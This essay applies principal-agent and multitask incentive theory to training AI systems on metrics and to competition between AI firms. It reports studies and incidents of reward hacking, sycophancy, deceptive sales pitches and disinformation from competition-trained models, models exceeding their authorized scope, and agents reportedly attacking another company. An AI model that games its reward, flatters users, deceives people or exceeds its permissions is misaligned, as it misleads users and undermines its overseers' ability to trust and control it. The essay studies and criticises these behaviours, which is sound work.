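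**Patient owners.** An owner who doesn't plan to sell soon gives little weight to today's share price. If the manager in the example gave it a weight of 5 percent instead of 20, she would borrow $1.6 million of earnings rather than $7.5 million, and the waste would fall from $2.8 million to about $0.1 million. The investment gap that Asker and colleagues found is evidence that patient ownership helps, though the natural gas case shows that the owners also need enough capital. Patient owners don't help with customers who leave for a better visible score, unless they accept lower profits for as long as that lasts.

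A firm with few rivals faces a lower α and may have profits to spare. It can use this slack to protect hidden quality, but it can just as easily use it to work less hard. English hospitals with few neighbors had lower death rates from heart attacks in the 1990s than those with many, but after 2006 hospitals in concentrated markets did worse. A firm with slack also has to keep the people who do the hidden work, who may have offers from rivals with stronger bonuses.

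## Applying the theory to AI systems trained on a metric

An AI system can't leave for a rival that offers a bigger bonus, so a firm that gives work to one avoids part of the problem it has with staff. But the firm still has to choose what to reward. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train AI systems, developers give a system's outputs a score, called the reward, and adjust the system so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. A developer who uses a metric such as sales or approval ratings as the reward is like an employer who pays by results.

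In 2019, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compared a faulty reward to an incomplete contract, which leaves out some of what the parties care about. In 2020, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used a principal-agent model to study rewards that only partly specify what people want, as Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan note in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026).

### From contract to training

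| In the theory | In employment | In training |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Employer | Developer |
| Agent | Worker | AI system |
| Measure | Sales or test scores | Reward |
| Incentive strength (α) | Commission rate | How hard training pushes toward a higher reward |
| Work done without a reward | What people do on a fixed salary | What the system already does before this training |
| Limit on effort | Time and fatigue | Computing time and length of answer |
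| Cost of risk | Varying income | None |

An AI system has no income at risk, so its risk aversion, *r*, is zero. Under the one-task theory, the incentive should then be as strong as possible, however noisy the reward. The only remaining reason to weaken it is distortion.

Distortion alone can be enough reason not to train a system on a metric, because Holmstrom and Milgrom's proof about the home contractor, their Proposition 1, doesn't depend on risk. Suppose a system already gives accurate answers, and training it on approval ratings would make it replace accuracy with flattery. If inaccurate answers are worthless to the developer, the developer should not train the system on approval ratings at all.

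A bonus stops influencing a worker soon after the employer withdraws it, but training changes an AI system itself, so a habit of flattery can persist after the developer stops rewarding it.

Incentive strength also needs a new definition. A worker weighs a higher commission against the effort of earning it. If training fully maximized reward and nothing else, multiplying every reward by ten would not change the result, because the same outputs would still score highest. In training, α matters only relative to something that limits how far reward is maximized, such as a penalty for changing the system too much.

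### Wang and Huang's model

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask theory to AI systems in general. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting gaps in the evaluation instead of doing the intended work. They assume that:

- the quality of an output has several dimensions,
- the evaluation covers only some of them,
- the system responds to the evaluation,
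- it has a fixed budget of effort to divide among the dimensions.

A fifth assumption concerns tools.

Let *wᵢ* be the true value of quality *i* to the developer and *rᵢ* its weight in the reward. The system behaves as if it gave each quality an effective weight of

λ*rᵢ* + (1 − λ)*wᵢ* if the evaluation covers the quality

(1 − λ)*wᵢ* if it doesn't

Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation, rather than the developer's real objective, drives the system's behavior. The distortion index, *Dᵢ*, is the effective weight divided by the true weight.

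Suppose a customer-service system has λ = 0.5. Clarity, friendliness and accuracy are equally valuable, but customers' ratings reflect only the first two. If each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, so effort has diminishing returns, the system divides its effort in proportion to the squares of the effective weights.

| | Clarity | Friendliness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
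| True weight | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight in the reward | 1.2 | 3 | Not covered |
| Distortion index | 1.1 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Best share of effort | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Actual share of effort | 22% | 73% | 5% |

The system delivers 89 percent of the attainable value. With square-root returns, this share is the cosine of the angle between the effective and true weights, so congruity matters here much as it does for a commission.

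Wang and Huang's main result is that every quality the evaluation doesn't cover gets less effort than it should, provided the best division of effort gives some to every quality. Uncovered qualities have the lowest index, so if one of them got as much effort as it should, the covered qualities would get more than they should, and the total would exceed the budget.

That result holds under their assumptions, but the index is less informative than Wang and Huang claim. They write that a covered quality gets too much effort whenever its index is above 1. In the example, clarity has an index of 1.1 and still gets too little effort, because so much of the budget goes to friendliness. A quality in this example gains effort only if its index exceeds about 1.35.

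They also claim that a quality with a higher index gets more effort, but this may not be true if the qualities differ in value. If accuracy were five times as valuable as clarity, it would get more effort despite its lower index. The index is a better measure of how far the effort on each quality is from the best level.

Measuring λ is also hard. Wang and Huang propose comparing the system's behavior with and without evaluation. But a system that learned to flatter in training may keep flattering afterwards, whether or not anyone is scoring it. The comparison would then yield an estimate of λ close to zero even though the reward had badly distorted the system.

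The word "inevitable" is also too strong. A single number can reflect every quality in the right proportions, and such a score would cause no distortion in Wang and Huang's model, although they treat an overall score as covering just one dimension because it is a single number. The distortion depends on which qualities the graders fail to detect, and a grader can miss inaccuracy whether it reports one number or twenty.

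### Whether more tools make distortion worse

The fifth assumption is that each tool a system can use adds at least one quality to check. Some pairs of tools add another, such as whether the system passes the right result from a search to a spreadsheet. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of tools. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly than that, the share of qualities it covers falls toward zero. Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking becomes more severe without limit.

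It follows that coverage falls, but not that severity rises. Suppose 40 percent of tool pairs interact, developers build two checks per tool, all qualities are equally valuable, and λ is 0.5. The table shows the loss of attainable value in two cases. In the first, each covered quality keeps a reward weight of 3. In the second, the reward weights always add up to the total true value of all the qualities, so each check carries more weight when there are fewer checks.

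| Tools | Qualities | Share covered | Loss with a fixed weight per check | Loss with a fixed total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28 | 71% | 8% | 5% |
| 100 | 2,080 | 10% | 18% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 200,800 | 1% | 4% | 80% |

If each check carries a fixed weight, the loss eventually shrinks, because the reward pulls effort toward very few qualities and leaves the rest in balance. The loss keeps growing only if all of the training pressure falls on the few qualities that developers can still check, which may well happen but is an extra assumption. A test of the final result, such as whether a booking went through, may also check many interactions at once.

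### When training on one behavior changes others

Under a fixed budget, all qualities compete for effort, which amounts to assuming that they are substitutes. Wang and Huang acknowledge that effort on one quality may improve another, but they expect this only to reduce the distortion. Experiments on trained systems show larger side effects, both helpful and harmful.

Training a model on a narrow task can have harmful effects on its other behavior. In a study by Betley and colleagues, a model trained to write insecure code began giving malicious advice on unrelated topics. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) puts the rate of misaligned answers on unrelated tasks at about 20 percent, up from zero. The training seems to have changed the model's general character, which is different from the diversion of limited effort that the theory describes. Commercial metrics can have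 similar effects. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports that training models to win sales, votes or social media engagement increased deception and disinformation.

The side effects can also be good. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5 percent of a model's usual training data with conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as honesty and caution. They compared it with a model trained with the same amount of computing on only the usual data. The new model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

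A second experiment used only health conversations for the 5 percent, and the resulting model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Honest medical advice and honest programming seem to be complements in this kind of training. But this training rewarded good behavior, and a model rewarded for sales might not show the same benefit. OpenAI was also testing its own models, partly on internal evaluations.

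In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), safety training on one task also carried over to another. When the model had restricted permissions, profitable rule violations fell from 45.2 to 27.4 percent of runs. After the training, the model also did more real work under broader permissions, so it wasn't simply doing less.

Developers can't yet predict well how training on one task will change a model's behavior on others. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the same mathematics training moved two models in opposite directions on many other tasks. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) tested several ways of forecasting such spillovers, and none was very accurate. The best method assumed that a model would change as other models had when trained with the same method and data.

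The latter study also provides evidence on the multitask model's prediction that rewarding either of two tasks has the same effect on the other. In reinforcement learning, the effect of one trait on another correlated fairly well with the reverse effect, at 0.56. The correlation was only 0.18 when models learned from examples instead of rewards. The multitask model is about rewards, so the relevant figure is 0.56, which partly supports the prediction.

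A developer therefore can't tell from the theory alone whether training on a metric will damage or improve the behavior the metric doesn't measure. The developer has to test that behavior separately, before and after training.

### What weak incentives mean in training

A developer can weaken the incentive by giving the metric less weight, penalizing departures from the starting model, or stopping early. The first two appear in a common training objective:

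α × average metric score − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π is the probability of an output under the trained model, and π₀ is its probability under the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π/π₀) over the trained model's outputs. It is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as they diverge.

*GARDO* (2025), a study of image generators, gives the solution for α = 1. For any α, the best π makes each output's probability proportional to

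π₀(*x*) × exp(α*R*(*x*)/β)

where *R*(*x*) is the metric score of output *x*. Only the ratio α/β matters, so halving the weight on the metric has the same effect as doubling the penalty. If the reward includes other terms, lowering the weight on the metric also changes the balance between it and them.

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and one scores a point higher on the metric. After training, the model gives the higher-scoring answer 56 percent of the time if α/β is 0.25, 73 percent if it is 1, and 98 percent if it is 4. The strongest incentive, with α/β at 4, is best if the metric ranks the two answers correctly, but the weakest does the least harm if the higher-scoring answer is flattery and the other is the truth.

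A penalty also keeps the starting model's faults, so a developer has no reason to stay close to a model that is already careless.

The KL penalty is also weak when a few outputs have very inaccurate scores. For example, the starting model might produce one output once in a million times, and that output might score 1,000 by exploiting a fault in the metric while all others score 1. If the trained model produces it 1 percent of the time, the average score rises from about 1 to 11, but the KL divergence is only 0.08. The chi-squared divergence, which squares the ratio of the probabilities, is about 100. This helps explain a result by Huang and colleagues, cited in *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), that a chi-squared penalty provides guarantees a KL penalty can't.

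Early stopping helps if training first improves true quality and later raises only the score, but it is hard to know when to stop. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a detector of reward hacking to decide. With the same standard reward, stopping when the detector found hacking worked better than a KL penalty, apparently because the penalty also blocked useful changes. The test used Llama 2 7B, a small and now old model, with GPT-4 as the judge.

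The distortion that training causes depends on how training reaches a given strength, as well as on the ratio α/β. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) examined a method that periodically replaces the starting model in the penalty with the current one. In theory, training in *k* such stages has the same solution as a single run with a penalty *k* times weaker, so it should increase the risk of reward hacking. Yet the staged method achieved significantly higher true quality.

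A developer can also train hard on the metric and reject any model that fails a separate check. The check must not contribute to the reward, or the model will learn to satisfy it. Even so, a developer who keeps retraining until a model passes is selecting for bad models that the check misses. If a check misses 5 percent of bad models, and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 bad models passes is 64 percent.

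Separating tasks is often easier with AI than with people, since the developer can run many copies of the same model. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan prove that a designer who gives each copy a different reward and then combines the outputs can get a mix of outputs that no single reward could produce. For example, copies that each search for papers on a different topic can together produce a balanced reading list.

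### People who compete with AI tools

AI also changes the multitask problem for people, because it makes some kinds of measured work much easier. *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) models a contest for prizes, such as a hiring test or a race for promotion. Contestants divide their effort between creative work, which depends on their own expertise, and mechanistic work, which follows known rules. Both raise the score, but the organizer values only the creative work and can't see how contestants divided their effort.

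AI raises the return to mechanistic work. When AI is weak, the contest identifies more able people because they score higher. As AI gets stronger, the contest distinguishes only the most able, and once AI is strong enough, everyone relies on mechanistic work alone and scores no longer reflect ability. Competition also leads the least able people to do more mechanistic work, but no more creative work, than they would without prizes.

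Qiu and colleagues recommend larger rewards for the top ranks, which is the opposite of weakening incentives. A simplified version with a fixed reward per point shows why. Let *a* units of creative work add ln(1 + *a*) to the score and *b* units of mechanistic work add 2 ln(1 + *b*), at a total cost of (*a* + *b*)²/2. At a reward of 1 per point, a contestant does one unit of mechanistic work and no creative work. At a reward of 3, she does 1.77 units of mechanistic work and 0.39 of creative work, because further mechanistic work has become less productive. If AI then doubles the return to mechanistic work, her creative work drops to zero, and only a reward above 3 will restore it.

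This works because creative work also raises the score, unlike discussion in the teacher example. An employer should ask whether the work it wants affects the measure at all before tying rewards more strongly to that measure. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether the extra creative work is worth the cost of the prizes.

The evidence comes from nearly 1,500 programs that contestants shared after machine-learning competitions on Kaggle. More skilled contestants used a larger number of creative techniques than others did, but about the same number of mechanistic ones. The competitions took place between 2010 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released, so they can't show what happens when AI becomes strong.

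### More code, less review

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year by using AI. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues usually review before merging. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

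The number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues checked whether developers were merely inflating the count. Pull requests got larger, which rules out the possibility that developers were simply splitting the same work into more of them. The extra pull requests included proportionally more new features and bug fixes, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The increase also followed each developer's adoption of AI rather than the announcement of the target.

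However, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, as before, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. The amount of careful review held steady as the volume of changes grew, so each change got less of it. This looks like effort diversion, since the target counted merged changes and ignored the quality of review. But a weaker target might not have helped much, because the AI tools would still have produced more code for the same reviewers.

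The effect on quality is uncertain. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but that figure does not measure security flaws or how hard the code will be to maintain. The company also had many new projects and no limit on spending for AI tools, so other firms may gain less.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Those who adopted the full range of AI tools made 180 percent more commits (recorded sets of changes) and worked on 50 percent more projects, but released only 30 percent more software. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise.

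Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks, such as review, rather than to diverted effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human work, so one is a poor replacement for the other. If output depended equally on code and human review with this elasticity, 2.8 times as much code without more review would raise output by 24 percent, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26 percent.

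A measure can therefore become a worse basis for pay even if nobody neglects any task. By these estimates, a commit now corresponds to less than half as much released software as before. A firm that paid per commit would have to cut the rate by 54 percent to keep its cost per release the same.

### Measuring what used to be unmeasured

AI may also weaken the case for low-powered incentives by making more work measurable. The school in the teacher example could safely pay more for test scores if it could also pay for discussion, and an AI system that judged every recorded lesson might make that possible.

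Qiu and colleagues show how this could work. They had a language model divide each contestant's program into blocks and count the creative and mechanistic techniques in each, since reading every program that closely by hand would have been expensive. They then checked the model's judgments against those of people and other models.

But none of those contestants knew that anyone would count their techniques. If prizes depended on the count, some would add techniques that look creative but do nothing. AI systems can also exploit written grading criteria, and *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) cites two papers from the same year on reward hacking against such rubrics. Wang and Huang conjecture that sufficiently capable systems will produce work that is harder to evaluate.

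The OpenAI experiment is better evidence about AI measurement, because the reward did depend on the measure. Jagadeesh and colleagues used a language model to generate the training conversations and paired each with criteria for traits such as honesty, which sales figures and click counts do not measure. The trained model then improved on most of the evaluations that were not used in its reward. If it had learned only to satisfy the criteria, its scores on those evaluations should have stayed flat or fallen.

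Measurement is less useful if nobody has time to act on the results. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers, who thought AI review improved quality and speed. Yet those who used it reported no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of code than those who didn't.

An employer that wants to base pay on an AI's ratings of work can first try this with a few teams and have human inspectors rate the same work separately. If the AI's ratings rise but the inspectors' ratings don't, the employer should keep the incentive weak.

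## Whether a firm can restrain its AI optimization when rivals do not

A developer whose system becomes less accurate as it trains on approval ratings can give the ratings less weight or stop using them. If its rivals don't do the same, it may lose customers to them. Restraint is profitable only if the profit lost on those customers is smaller than the costs the developer avoids, such as refunds, fines and the loss of customers who later learn that the system misled them.

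### Two shops and a sales pitch

In an invented example, two online shops compete for 10,000 shoppers and earn $20 on each sale. Both use AI to write their sales pitches. Each shop makes 5,000 sales if both train their systems to raise sales or if neither does. If only one does, it makes 5,600 and the other makes 4,400. But training also leads the system to exaggerate, which misleads 1 percent of that shop's customers, who lose $300 each.

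A shop that trains while the other holds back earns an extra $12,000, and 56 of its customers lose a total of $16,800. If the other shop is already training, joining in recovers $12,000 of profit, and 50 customers lose a total of $15,000. The best choice depends on how much of the customers' loss the shop bears through refunds, penalties or lost business.

| Share of the loss that the shop bears | Best choice |
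|---|---|
| Below 71% | Train, whatever the other shop does |
| 71% to 80% | Do the same as the other shop |
| Above 80% | Hold back, whatever the other shop does |

If each shop bears half the loss, both train. They sell no more than before, each pays $7,500 for the harm, and neither can do better by stopping alone. If each bears between 71 and 80 percent of the loss, each would forgo training as long as it could count on the other to do the same, so a promise that both can check would be enough to prevent the training.

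A shop could train its AI as hard as its rival does and still show restraint by blocking the false pitches. It would lose only the sales that those pitches would have brought in.

AI may push firms toward the top row of the table. When a firm can generate and test hundreds of pitches at almost no cost, even a tiny gain in sales is worth pursuing, and a firm that doesn't pursue it falls behind sooner. Much of the harm also falls on people who can't make the firm compensate them, such as voters who believe a false campaign message.

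### What El and Zou found

In *Moloch's Bargain*, Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University tested how training a model for competitive success changes its behavior. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories.

A model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or story. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, simulated an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who compared the messages, commented on them and chose one.

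El and Zou trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, a model learned to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred. In text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. They then compared the trained models with the untrained ones on 1,024 new items for each job, and had GPT-4o check the messages for several kinds of harm. All figures in the table are percentages, and each win rate compares a trained model with the same model before training.

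| | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, untrained | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales** | | | | | | |
| Win rate | – | 50.1 | 50.5 | – | 56.3 | 55.9 |
| Misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| **Elections** | | | | | | |
| Win rate | – | 52.4 | 53.0 | – | 54.2 | 54.9 |
| Disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
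| Populist rhetoric | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| **Social media** | | | | | | |
| Win rate | – | 55.4 | 57.5 | – | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| Disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Encouraging unsafe behavior | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Harm increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. One model trained with text feedback advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. The exception was Llama on social media, where it won more often after training and spread less disinformation.

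The percentages in the paper's abstract sound more dramatic than these levels. Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose by 57 percent with rejection fine-tuning, from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15. If the pitches are independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large more than a quarter of the time. The rise in Qwen's social media disinformation is far too large to be chance. Most of the other increases are too small to be convincing on their own, but together they are stronger evidence because so many are in the same direction.

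The abstract also pairs mismatched figures. It sets a 6.3 percent gain in sales beside a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing. Both come from Llama, but the sales gain is from rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by 5.7 percent, and the 14.0 percent rise is from text feedback. The election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in harm. The reported gains are percentage points above an even split, so they don't measure growth in total sales or votes.

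El and Zou also report a strong correlation between winning more and doing more harm in eight of the ten combinations. Each correlation is based on at most three data points, the untrained model and its two trained versions, so it adds little evidence.

They repeated the experiment with simulated people who had an age, sex, income and education but no biography. The trained models won by similar or larger margins. Misrepresentation and populist rhetoric again rose, by averages of 18 and 19 percent. But election disinformation didn't change on average, encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly, and social media disinformation rose in only one of four cases. Some of the harm therefore depends on what a particular audience rewards.

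Real people responded to the sales pitches much as the simulated shoppers had. They preferred the pitch from Llama trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent, compared with 55.9 percent in the simulation. The participants only said which pitch would make them more likely to buy. They spent no money and never found out whether a product matched its description.

Most of the advantage probably didn't come from lying. After text feedback, 2.60 percent of Llama's pitches misrepresented the product. If all of those pitches won, and honest ones would have won half the time, replacing them all with honest ones would lower the win rate by 1.3 points, from 55.9 to 54.6 percent. The same calculation for Qwen's social media posts lowers the win rate from 57.5 to 55.1 percent. A firm could apparently remove the falsehoods that GPT-4o can detect and still keep most of the benefit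 of training.

However, when El and Zou reviewed 20 examples of each kind of harm by hand, they found that GPT-4o's checks had missed four of the ten messages that encouraged unsafe behavior. They suggest using such checks during training too, but a model can learn to satisfy a check that affects its reward.

No firm in this experiment chose to hold back, so the closest stand-in is the untrained model, which wins about 42 to 50 percent of comparisons against its trained versions, depending on the model and the job. That roughly indicates how much a firm would immediately lose by not training at all. The split in the shop example is based on Llama's sales pitches, where the untrained model wins about 44 percent. Untrained Qwen is at almost no disadvantage in the sales task. The experiment has no refunds, repeat purchases, fines or reputations, so it can't measure how much of the harm would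 eventually fall on the seller. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication.

The researchers also found a limit that applies to several competitors at once. OpenAI's training service rejected their election data when they tried to train GPT-4o-mini, but it had no comparable rule for sales or social media. If a supplier refuses to train its models on campaign messages, campaigns that use those models don't have to worry that a rival will train them that way.

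### Why a firm may choose not to check

Someone has to find false claims before they can be blocked. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that firms will often find it cheaper to leave AI work unchecked, even when they know some of it is wrong.

In their model, a firm uses AI for a task when that costs less than a worker's wage, *w*. It has an expert check the result only if checking costs less than the amount the firm is willing to spend, *B*. The cost of checking is

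*w* × time until mistakes show up / experts' experience

More computing power keeps lowering the cost of doing the work, but not the cost of checking it. As a result, there are more and more tasks that AI can do cheaply but nobody can afford to check.

Checking may become more expensive, because people learn to check work by doing it and AI takes over much of the junior work first. In the simplest version of the model, if firms halve junior work and don't replace it with other practice, experience eventually halves and the cost of checking doubles. Firms could use AI as the checker, but Catalini and colleagues warn that systems of similar design tend to miss the same mistakes.

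They measure the resulting harm as

(1 − τ) × (1 − *s*) × *L*

where *L* is the amount of work AI does, *s* is the share that people check, and τ is the degree to which the system does what people intended. If AI does 1,000 tasks, people check 60 percent of them, and 90 percent of the rest turn out as intended, 40 tasks go wrong unnoticed.

A firm chooses how much of its AI's work to check by comparing the cost of checking with what it would have to pay for failures. Suppose it uses AI for 1,000 tasks, and 100 of them will go wrong unless someone checks them. Each failure does $500 of damage. Some tasks are easier to check than others, so checking a share *v* of the tasks costs $25,000 × *v*².

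If the firm has to pay for all the damage, it checks every task, at a cost of $25,000. If it pays only $50 per failure, it does best by checking 10 percent of the tasks, which costs $250. The 90 remaining failures then cost the firm $4,500 and other people $40,500. A firm that checked everything would spend $20,250 more than a rival that checked 10 percent. This is what Catalini and colleagues mean when they call unverified deployment privately rational.

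One firm's checking also helps others, since it produces tools and records of failure that the whole industry can use, but the firm that pays for them gets only a small part of the benefit. And if buyers can't tell checked work from unchecked work, they won't pay extra for checking, so careful firms lose business to cheaper ones.

Catalini and colleagues want governments to make firms pay for more of the damage. In the example, raising the firm's payment from $50 to $250 per failure would lead it to check half its tasks. Firms whose AI acts with little supervision would have to carry insurance or post financial guarantees. Standard incident reports and audit trails would help insurers set premiums. Governments would also pay for shared records of failures and for simulators where people could learn to check AI's work. Democracies could protect careful firms from careless foreign competitors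 by restricting uncertified AI services.

Liability is likely to be weakest where work is hardest to check. If a mistake takes ten years to appear, an expert can't easily spot it beforehand, and a court may be unable to tell afterward who caused it. The firm may also have closed by then. Catalini and colleagues recognize that private insurers may be unable to cover the damage that the most advanced systems could do.

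The argument is theoretical and includes no data on how much firms spend on checking. The part about market failure is only a sketch, and the full treatment is left to a later version. The basic logic is sound, but its importance depends on what share of the damage firms now pay for and on whether buyers can recognize careful work.

### When buyers will pay for checking

The same example gives a reason to think that careful firms can survive. Checking everything costs the firm $20.25 more per task but saves other people $40.50. If those people are the firm's customers and can see that it checks its work, they should be willing to pay a price that covers the extra cost. Customers have no reason to pay more if the losses fall on outsiders.

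Catalini and colleagues expect buyers to pay more for work that comes with reliable proof of how the firm produced and approved it. They also think some AI companies will sell guaranteed results instead of software. These companies' advantage would come from checking results well enough to afford the guarantee. Safelite's charge for broken windshields worked similarly.

This is more plausible for business software than for a free chatbot. A company that uses AI to process invoices loses money when the AI makes mistakes, and it can test the AI on a sample of invoices before signing a contract. A chatbot user who enjoys flattery may never count it as a fault. In an election, the campaign is the paying customer, but a false message harms everyone who has to live with the result.

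AI shopping assistants could strengthen or weaken the market for reliable sellers. Catalini and colleagues expect the assistants to choose using data and ignore persuasion, which would reward sellers whose claims are accurate. El and Zou expect sellers to train AI systems of their own to persuade the assistants. Their experiment gives some support to that view, because the trained pitches swayed simulated shoppers played by an AI model. But those shoppers saw only the pitches, and an assistant that could look up return rates or independent tests might be much harder to persuade.

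### OpenAI's flattering update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it on April 28. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces part of the sycophancy to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI trains its models on several rewards, and it believes that this one and other changes together weakened the influence of the main reward, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The explanation fits the multitask theory, in which a stronger reward for approval can reduce honesty even if the reward for honesty stays the same. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that separated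 the effects of the changes.

User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. The model did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery at that stage. It went with the users' response and later called that the wrong decision.

A firm that stops training its models on user approval can still optimize for approval by choosing which versions to release. Suppose a company builds ten versions of a model without using approval ratings, and they differ only in how much they flatter users. If it releases the one that users like best, that version will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations more flattering than a typical one.

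OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as a reason to block a release, even when user trials look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a better measure if people come to see through flattery, but not if they stay happy with it.

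The withdrawal shows that a company can quickly give up a popular feature when the harm is obvious. It is weaker evidence about whether the company would keep holding back while rivals gained on it.

### Usage targets under competition

OpenAI had a lot to lose. In a news report that Low (2025) reposted, someone who had worked on the model said it produced a "wow" bump in the number of daily users. According to the same report, chief executive Sam Altman thought the company had since dealt with the worst of that approach and could now benefit from it.

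By August 2025, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. The company said the new model was less sycophantic, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, but many users were upset, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back. Some users had formed emotional bonds with the old model, according to *The day ChatGPT went cold* (2025), a New York Times article carried by The Star.

In October, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI was facing "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. The New York Times, quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, reported this from four employees with access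 to the company's internal messages. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the spring model, but others at the company overruled the team.

Oreskovic and Clifford (2025) reported in Fortune that Altman declared a "code red" in December to concentrate on OpenAI's core products. The report that Low reposted says rivals were taking market share, and that OpenAI might be unable to pay for its computing contracts if this continued.

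A usage target doesn't prove that OpenAI made ChatGPT flattering again. The company told the New York Times that it aims for "healthy engagement" and tracks whether people return because that shows ChatGPT is useful, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. But people return both to useful products and to a chatbot that agrees with everything they say, and a count of daily users can't distinguish between the two. The same investigation, as printed in The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), reported that OpenAI had by then made the chatbot safer.

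OpenAI did eventually retire GPT-4o. In January 2026 it announced a retirement date of February 13, and it kept to that date despite users' complaints that the replacement was cold. By then only 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's users still used GPT-4o every day, or about 100,000 people by Fortune's (2026) estimate. The immediate cost to the company therefore looks small, though the figure leaves out anyone who had already moved to a rival.

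OpenAI seems to have been willing to remove a harmful behavior once it became a public problem, but not to give up usage growth as a goal. Much of this account comes from unnamed employees, and it covers only one company. It still fits the shop example, because public criticism made OpenAI bear more of the harm.

### Holding back on safety grounds

A company loses some popularity if it gives less weight to approval ratings. It can lose a whole generation of products if it pauses training or cancels a release because a system might do serious damage. But that damage may also be easier to trace to the company, and its customers may want the delay too.

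Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026). A company with a lead can lose some time and still be ahead, much as a firm with few rivals can protect hidden quality. But if two companies are level, neither has a lead, so neither pauses, even if each would have been willing to pause along with the other.

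OpenAI went further in September 2026, when it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). There is no sign that OpenAI made the decision conditional on its rivals' actions.

The decision may not have been a sacrifice. A business that gives an AI system access to its files and accounts has good reason to avoid one that exceeds its instructions. OpenAI had also just seen what such a system could do, since its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) found that its own agents had probably attacked another AI company in July. OpenAI could still sell its existing model, GPT-6 Astra, so it gave up an improvement but kept its main product.

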